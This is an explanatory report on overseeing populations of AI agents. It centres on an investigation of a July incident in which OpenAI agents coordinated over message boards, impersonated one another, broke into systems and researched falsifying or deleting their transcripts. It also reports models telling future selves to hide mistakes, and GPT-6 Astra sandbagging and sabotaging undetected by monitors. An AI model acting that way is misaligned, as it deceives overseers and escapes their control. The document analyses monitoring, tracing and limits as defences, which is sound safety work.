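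Sharing a model also does not make agents interchangeable. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information, and that synergy requires parts that differ in function or context. The agents at OpenAI had different tasks, budgets and histories. A test like Riedl's could help measure how much their contributions complemented one another. A full calculation is impractical for six or more agents, so researchers would have to examine small subsets of the 1,200. The investigators did not attempt this.

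The agents' similarity and common problem therefore explain well why the group formed and why so few members needed persuading, but the group's organisation better explains what it did next. Together, the four signs support a limited form of collective agency, closer to that of a loose coalition than that of a company. List and Pettit's theory allows a group to have a goal that its members lack, but there is no clear evidence that this group had one.

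Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, makes the stronger claim that the OpenAI agents behaved like a tribe, with shared norms, personal sacrifices and lasting institutions, and that these appeared in the same order as in human evolution. Morris contrasts a tribe with a swarm, such as a flock of birds, in which each member reacts to its neighbours. The contrast is helpful, because simple reactions to neighbours would not produce vetoes or handover notes. The comparison with evolution is much weaker. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of vetoes, owners and appeals to honour, so the agents could reuse these ideas without evolving them. Morris also writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, but messages about "the collective" are not evidence of consciousness.

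### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves.

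OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so many of the published extracts are paraphrases. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

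Critics argue that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent, since the company under investigation chose the questions, could edit the answers and controls whether the same people are invited back. However, OpenAI provided much more data on the second and third visits, and the report is not favourable to the company. The criticism is strongest on what the investigators could not examine. They cannot explain how agents began using the boards, because the one transcript they saw from before 6 July shows an agent finding a board that others were already using, and OpenAI has said that agents used such boards in training from May.

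Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the agents' own view of events, and warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", which was part of an agent's name, was a stage of a project.

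These weaknesses make the evidence that agents sacrificed their own interests for the group less certain than the evidence that they communicated and divided up the work. The investigators could check the number of messages against the board, and they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had. Judgements about why an agent volunteered, or how well a team worked together, depend much more on the AI's summaries.

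## What oversight of a population requires

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the July break-in because OpenAI had kept the agents' messages and transcripts, and because most of the messages were in plain English. But they did so weeks afterwards. Overseers who want to prevent or stop harm have four tasks:

- reading what the agents write to one another and to themselves
- tracing each action to an agent and to the principal behind it
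- limiting what the agents can do together
- testing the agents as a group

No single task is enough to oversee a population of agents. For example, reading messages would not reveal pricing agents that keep prices high without sending any. Limiting what agents can do may work even if nobody understands their messages.

### Reading 70,000 messages

At 30 seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files on the agents' board would take one person about 583 hours to read. Keeping up during the five-day incident would have taken about five people reading day and night, or about 20 working in shifts.

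A large company could afford that, but the transcripts of the agents' own work are far longer. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined were that long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

Overseers therefore need AI models to do most of the reading. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 messages are important, and an AI monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 63 important messages and about 700 unimportant ones. People could check all of these in a little over six hours, but they would miss the other seven important messages.

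A second monitor with the same accuracy would leave less than one important message undetected on average, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's. If both made the same mistakes, all seven would still go undetected. This is most likely when the monitors run on the same model. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may also accept the excuses that the agents accept, as METR's AI reader apparently did. Using another developer's model helps, but probably less than hoped, because accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

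A monitor can be less capable than the agents it reads. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, points out that when agents reason in natural language, people can check the reasoning themselves and can also use weaker models that they have more reason to trust. But a weaker model may not understand a complicated plan, so overseers have to balance trust against ability.

The harmful messages a monitor misses are hard to count because they are rare. In the example, only about one in 10,000 unflagged messages is harmful, so a person who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Overseers can learn more by adding harmful messages of their own to a copy of the log and counting how many the monitor flags. This works only to the extent that the added messages resemble what real agents write.

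### Having a record and understanding it

A complete record in plain English can still mislead readers. In an experiment Baronchelli describes, populations of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen called the objects "red" or "green", although they had no information about colour.

In a follow-up with 20 populations, the researchers compared the words that pairs of agents chose for an object towards the end of the game. Agents from the same population chose the same word 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different populations, even after the researchers paired the objects in whichever way gave the most agreement. An overseer who knew what "red" means in English would still not have known which object the agents meant.

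Such meanings can also affect what agents do. In one simulated town, an agent turned the phrase "clean null" into a result code in a grading tool. To interpret that result, a reader had to know what the tool counted as a proper test. Agents in the simulated towns built 50 tools that others could call by name, and 29 of these were each used by at least eight of the ten agents in a town. A new word that spreads quickly may therefore mean that the population can do something new.

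Baronchelli concludes that overseers have to read agents' words alongside their actions, which also suggests a way to test legibility. An overseer could show a reader the messages up to a certain moment, ask what the agents will do next, and compare the answer with what they did. If the reader finds every sentence clear but predicts no better than someone who has not seen the messages, the reader has not understood them. If predictions improve when the reader gets a glossary, the glossary is probably right.

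### A chain of thought that reveals less

Investigators can use messages to see how agents coordinate, and an agent's chain of thought can also show them why it took part. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, reports that Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, fears losing this evidence. He warns that models that are harder to monitor have more opportunity to do things people do not intend. If models begin to reason in their own language, an investigator looking for an agent's reasons may find "numbers everywhere" and be unable to read them.

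OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports measuring lower monitorability in Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this definition from OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests.

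OpenAI tested Astra both without trying to change what it revealed and under adversarial conditions, where researchers encouraged it to evade monitoring. Under adversarial conditions, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% against 16.1%, according to Forkast. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that in one test, telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, which would leave the monitor less evidence to collect.

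Forkast links the less legible reasoning to a design called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its hidden states through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. A 60-layer model that used every layer four times would perform 240 layers' worth of calculation between readable tokens. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, as saying the reported design, if real, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Eadicicco reports that OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its chain of thought.

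OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks.

However, a drop in flags is hard to interpret when a model reveals less. If a monitor that used to catch 80 of every 100 harmful acts now caught only 40, the number of flags would halve even if the model behaved the same way. How far this applies to Astra depends on how much the flags relied on its chain of thought rather than its actions. In a later change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

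OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra with tools, and it says the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. In a population, the messages between agents are another source of evidence. An agent can reason privately, but if it communicates in text, it still has to tell its partners enough for them to do their part. Its messages may therefore stay informative after its chain of thought no longer is, unless developers replace the messages with hidden states too.

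### Rules about the language agents use

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would bar the company's models from using neuralese, whether to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes the draft's rationale: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it".

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the draft code forbids models from obscuring the record of their actions, hiding information from human auditors or resisting shutdown. If a model can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task.

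Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of consultation and does not yet use it to train models, so there is no evidence yet of how well models would follow it or what compliance would cost. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is meant to guide development from 2027. It covers only Microsoft's own MAI models and, as Hennis points out, not the many other models that the company hosts for its customers.

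A rule against neuralese would make some work slower. Eadicicco reports that having a model write out its reasoning costs more and takes longer than letting it work internally. LatentMAS was four times as fast as teams that communicated in text, which suggests that the loss could be large, but that comparison used only small models.

Agora's agents showed that documented formats can achieve much of neuralese's efficiency for routine messages. A rule could therefore allow any format whose meaning the overseer can look up, rather than only English. Agents would then lose efficiency mainly on complicated reasoning and unusual requests, which fixed formats handle badly.

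Latent communication between agents is the easiest form to check for, because engineers have to build the connection. To look for that connection, an inspector needs access to the software, not just the final answers that a customer sees.

Reasoning inside a model is harder to regulate. Every language model calculates with hidden states between tokens, so a ban has to set a limit, such as a maximum amount of calculation per readable token. A rule against invented text codes would need something like the prediction test, with an agreed score below which messages count as unreadable.

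Competition makes enforcement even harder, because a developer that follows such a rule alone takes on a burden that its rivals avoid. According to Baronchelli, Microsoft argues that advanced agents should get more autonomy in AI research only if they can be monitored. If governments applied that condition to every developer, it would remove the disadvantage and limit the burden to work where a hidden plan could do the most damage.

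The most serious objection to relying on readable text is that a model can write clear English that does not reflect what it is doing. Scribner reports that OpenAI found some models had left instructions telling their future selves to hide mistakes from users. Microsoft notes that agents in the July incident researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts.

These cases show that a model can write readable text and still be dishonest. But the instructions to cover up mistakes were also readable, so people could find them. A rule that agents must write in human language is therefore worth having if overseers treat what the agents write as claims to check against records that the agents cannot alter.

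### Tracing actions to agents and principals

A record of actions is of limited use unless it shows who acted. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems, outside the agents themselves, that would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and remedy harm. For the shop that hired a courier's agent, tracing would depend on three kinds of information:

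| Information | Example | What people could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | This is courier agent 4471, started on 9 March | Which of many identical copies acted |
| Link to a principal | Agent 4471 acts for Mill Lane Couriers and may spend up to 50 euros | Who has to answer for the agent |
| Activity log | At 14:02 it accepted the job, and at 14:03 it hired a subcontractor | What the agent did, and in what order |

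The identifier has to refer to a running agent and not just to its model, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. It also has to be hard to forge, since agents on the July message board sometimes impersonated one another. When one agent hires another, the record should show who authorised the hiring and how much authority the hired agent received. If the shop's agent may spend up to 12 euros, no subcontractor should be able to commit the shop to more.

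In Microsoft's December 2026 report, Smith similarly recommends that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Smith also recommends that controls outside the model enforce those limits and keep records that others can verify.

Tracing was comparatively easy in July because OpenAI held every agent's transcript. In an open population, the shop, the courier and the subcontractor would each hold part of the record. Baronchelli points out in *AI: the swarm is here* that a group's plan may be spread across agents and files so that no single trace contains all of it. Investigators would have to combine logs from many companies, which requires compatible identifiers, accurate timestamps and a legal right to see the logs.

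**Privacy.** The logs that make tracing possible also contain people's addresses, purchases and medical appointments, and the highest prices companies would pay. A central database of these logs would be valuable to thieves and to governments that want to monitor their citizens. Each company could instead keep its own logs and disclose the relevant part when a dispute arises, but a company at fault would then hold the evidence against itself.

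Identifiers can work like vehicle number plates, which anyone can read but only certain authorities can link to an owner. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, also discusses digital credentials and cryptographic proofs, which could let an agent prove that it has an accountable owner without revealing the owner's name to everyone it deals with.

**Open access.** If every website required an identifier, the organisations that issue them could decide who may use agents. A student who runs a free model at home might have to pay for a certificate, and people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers, might lose it.

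The requirement to have an owner on record could depend on the risk an agent poses. It is needed for an agent that borrows money but hardly for one that reads a public timetable. Smith proposes a risk-based version of banks' "know your customer" checks for those who obtain very large amounts of computing power or special access to dangerous capabilities.

Linking agents to principals also shows how many independent parties are involved. A regulator could see, for example, that 1,000 online shops belong to one company. Identification does not prevent harm by itself, but it deters principals who have something to lose and lets overseers know whose agents to stop.

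### Limits on what agents can do together

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of protection: safety measures for each agent, market design, continuous monitoring and regulation. Some of these limit what a population can do even when overseers do not understand its plans.

**Separation** restricts which agents can affect one another. If an operator divides 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50, the number of pairs that can interact falls from 499,500 to 24,500, and an error that starts in one group can reach at most 50 agents. The July incident showed that separation has to cover everything the agents share, including places to download software, not only message channels. OpenAI says it has since introduced stricter isolation for its most capable models.

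Tomašev and colleagues also want barriers between an agent economy and the human one. For example, agents might negotiate freely inside a closed market, but a person or a separate program would have to approve anything that leaves it. Complete separation would make most markets pointless, because their trades eventually have to be carried out in the real world, such as by sending a van to collect a parcel.

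**Rate limits** cap how often agents can act or how many others they can contact. In the example of a false claim with a 15% chance of adoption, a cap of six contacts instead of ten would mean that each agent that adopts the claim spreads it to an average of 0.9 others instead of 1.5, so the claim would die out. Rate limits also give supervisors more time to respond. If a round takes ten minutes instead of ten seconds, six rounds pass between hourly log checks instead of 360. But rate limits also slow warnings and corrections, unless the operator exempts them.

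**Automatic pauses** stop activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, as the futures exchange's software did during the 2010 crash. A pause may need to apply to all agents at once, since the trading firms' separate pauses that day worsened the crash. The operator also has to decide what happens to unfinished work, since halting a hospital's agents halfway through a transfer could be dangerous.

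Smith recommends that high-risk systems have a "safety brake", controlled from outside, that can pause, isolate or shut down agents. Under Microsoft's draft code, autonomous work should also have an agreed stopping condition, and a model that reaches it may not restart without new authorisation. The brake works whether or not the agent cooperates, while the stopping rule relies on the model's training.

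**Market rules** change what agents gain from harmful behaviour. If restaurants take a deposit for each booking, it becomes expensive for an assistant to reserve every table in town. For resources that many agents want, Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which each person's agent starts with the same budget, so that the richest people don't always win.

Such rules may work better than instructions. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which telling agents not to collude could fail when they gained from colluding, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. A rule can still have unintended effects, because agents will adapt to whatever it rewards.

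People have tried all four kinds of limit somewhere, but seldom on large populations of language-model agents:

| Limit | Where people have tried it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | AI companies' tests, including the one that failed in July | Whether it holds when agents need shared tools |
| Rate limits | Ordinary websites and online services | Whether they stop errors from spreading among agents |
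| Automatic pauses | Stock and futures exchanges | What to measure, and who could pause an open population |
| Market rules | Human markets and small simulations of agents | Whether they work against agents that can communicate |

In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues explain that who can impose a limit depends on who governs the agents. A company that runs every agent in a team can impose all four limits. In a shared marketplace, no member can pause another's agents unless the rules allow it, so members must agree on those powers beforehand. In an open environment, a company can narrowly restrict what its own agents do, or let them act more freely and depend on standards, public infrastructure and collective action that it doesn't control.

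### Testing groups of different sizes and mixtures

Limits and monitors have to suit the population they are used on. Tests on one agent or one group size cannot establish whether they do, as the reversal in Llama populations of six or more agents showed. Tests should also vary the models the agents run on, because a mixed group can behave differently from a uniform one.

Pierucci and colleagues add other conditions to vary, including which messages the agents can see, whether they act in turn or at the same time, and how much they remember. If a harmful pattern disappears when agents can no longer see one another's choices, visibility is probably part of the cause. In a simulated news feed, the researchers separately varied a story's displayed likes and its position to test whether agents herd towards a story because others liked it or because it was at the top.

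Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes expensive. Suppose a company tests groups of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with five mixtures of models, three levels of visibility and three lengths of memory. Running each of the 180 combinations 20 times takes 3,600 runs and about a million agents, 90% of them in the groups of 1,000.

Even that programme could miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, 20 runs have an 82% chance of missing it. The company would need about 300 runs of that combination to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers can save money by exploring many conditions with small groups and using large groups only for the most worrying conditions. But they may then miss failures that appear only in large groups, which are a main reason for testing populations.

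Some difficulties of testing do not depend on the number of runs. Testing agents that can act on real systems requires a realistic copy of those systems, or the test may cause harm, as the July test did. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend comparing simulated populations with observations of real ones. A mismatch would mean the simulation had left out something important or something else had influenced the behaviour.

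Testers also need to include the safeguards in their tests. Baronchelli notes that when OpenAI removed a message board, its agents created another, so the removal changed how they coordinated but did not stop them from coordinating. A safeguard that works at first may fail once the agents have adapted, and a short test would not show this.

A single company can choose the agents in a team, test them together, and repeat the tests whenever it changes a model. Nobody can test an open population this way in advance, because its future members are unknown and any owner can replace a model at any time. The operator of a marketplace could instead admit a few agents at first, watch them under strict limits, and relax the limits as the number grows. Smith calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release. Such tests could include groups of copies of a model, but could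 not reproduce all the unfamiliar agents those copies will later meet.

### Governing the environment and assigning responsibility

Nobody can test every mixture of agents, so it may be more practical to govern the environment they share. Bariach and Law argued in November 2026 for governing this environment as well as the agents in it. Pierucci and colleagues give a reason to expect this approach to work, which is that designers decide whom each agent may contact, what it can see and what it can remember.

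A change to the environment affects all agents, including those whose developers were careless. It is also a suitable response to harms that arise regardless of which agents are present. In Critch's story of the production web, for example, reforming a single company would achieve little.

The approach gives a lot of power to whoever runs the environment. A marketplace operator that can exclude dangerous agents can also exclude its rivals' agents, and one that earns a fee on every sale has a reason to tolerate high prices. Outsiders would therefore need a way to inspect the operator's rules and appeal against its decisions. On the open internet, agents may interact without any such operator.

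It is also unclear who should pay when agents cause harm together and none of them is at fault. Suppose a power grid can supply 5% more electricity than usual. Ten companies' agents see the same forecast, and each buys an extra 1% at the same moment. Each purchase is reasonable and within the rules, but together they cause a blackout that costs households one million euros. The law could assign the loss in several ways:

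| Rule | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for negligence | Nobody, if every company took reasonable care | The households bear the loss |
| Liability in proportion to contribution | Each company pays 100,000 euros | Someone has to prove what every agent did |
| Joint liability for the whole loss | Households can claim everything from any one company, which can then seek shares from the rest | A careful company may have to pay for others that are bankrupt or abroad |
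| Strict liability for the market's operator, whether or not it was careless | The operator | Some environments have no operator |
| A compensation fund | All companies that use agents, through a levy | Careful and careless companies pay alike unless the levy depends on risk |

Giving every agent an accountable owner, as Smith recommends, does not settle the question, because all ten agents in the example have owners and none of the owners did anything wrong. A developer's published principles do not settle it either. Hennis notes that Microsoft's draft code makes the organisations that deploy its models responsible for using them appropriately, but leaves everyone's legal and contractual duties unchanged.

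A long-standing principle in the economics of law places liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a team, that is usually the principal, which chose the agents and can stop them. In the blackout, it is probably the market's operator, because only the operator could see all ten orders and delay some of them. Liability would give the operator a reason to install and test automatic pauses. But if the liability were too heavy, companies might stop running shared markets, and agents would deal with one another in open environments where nobody sees all the orders.
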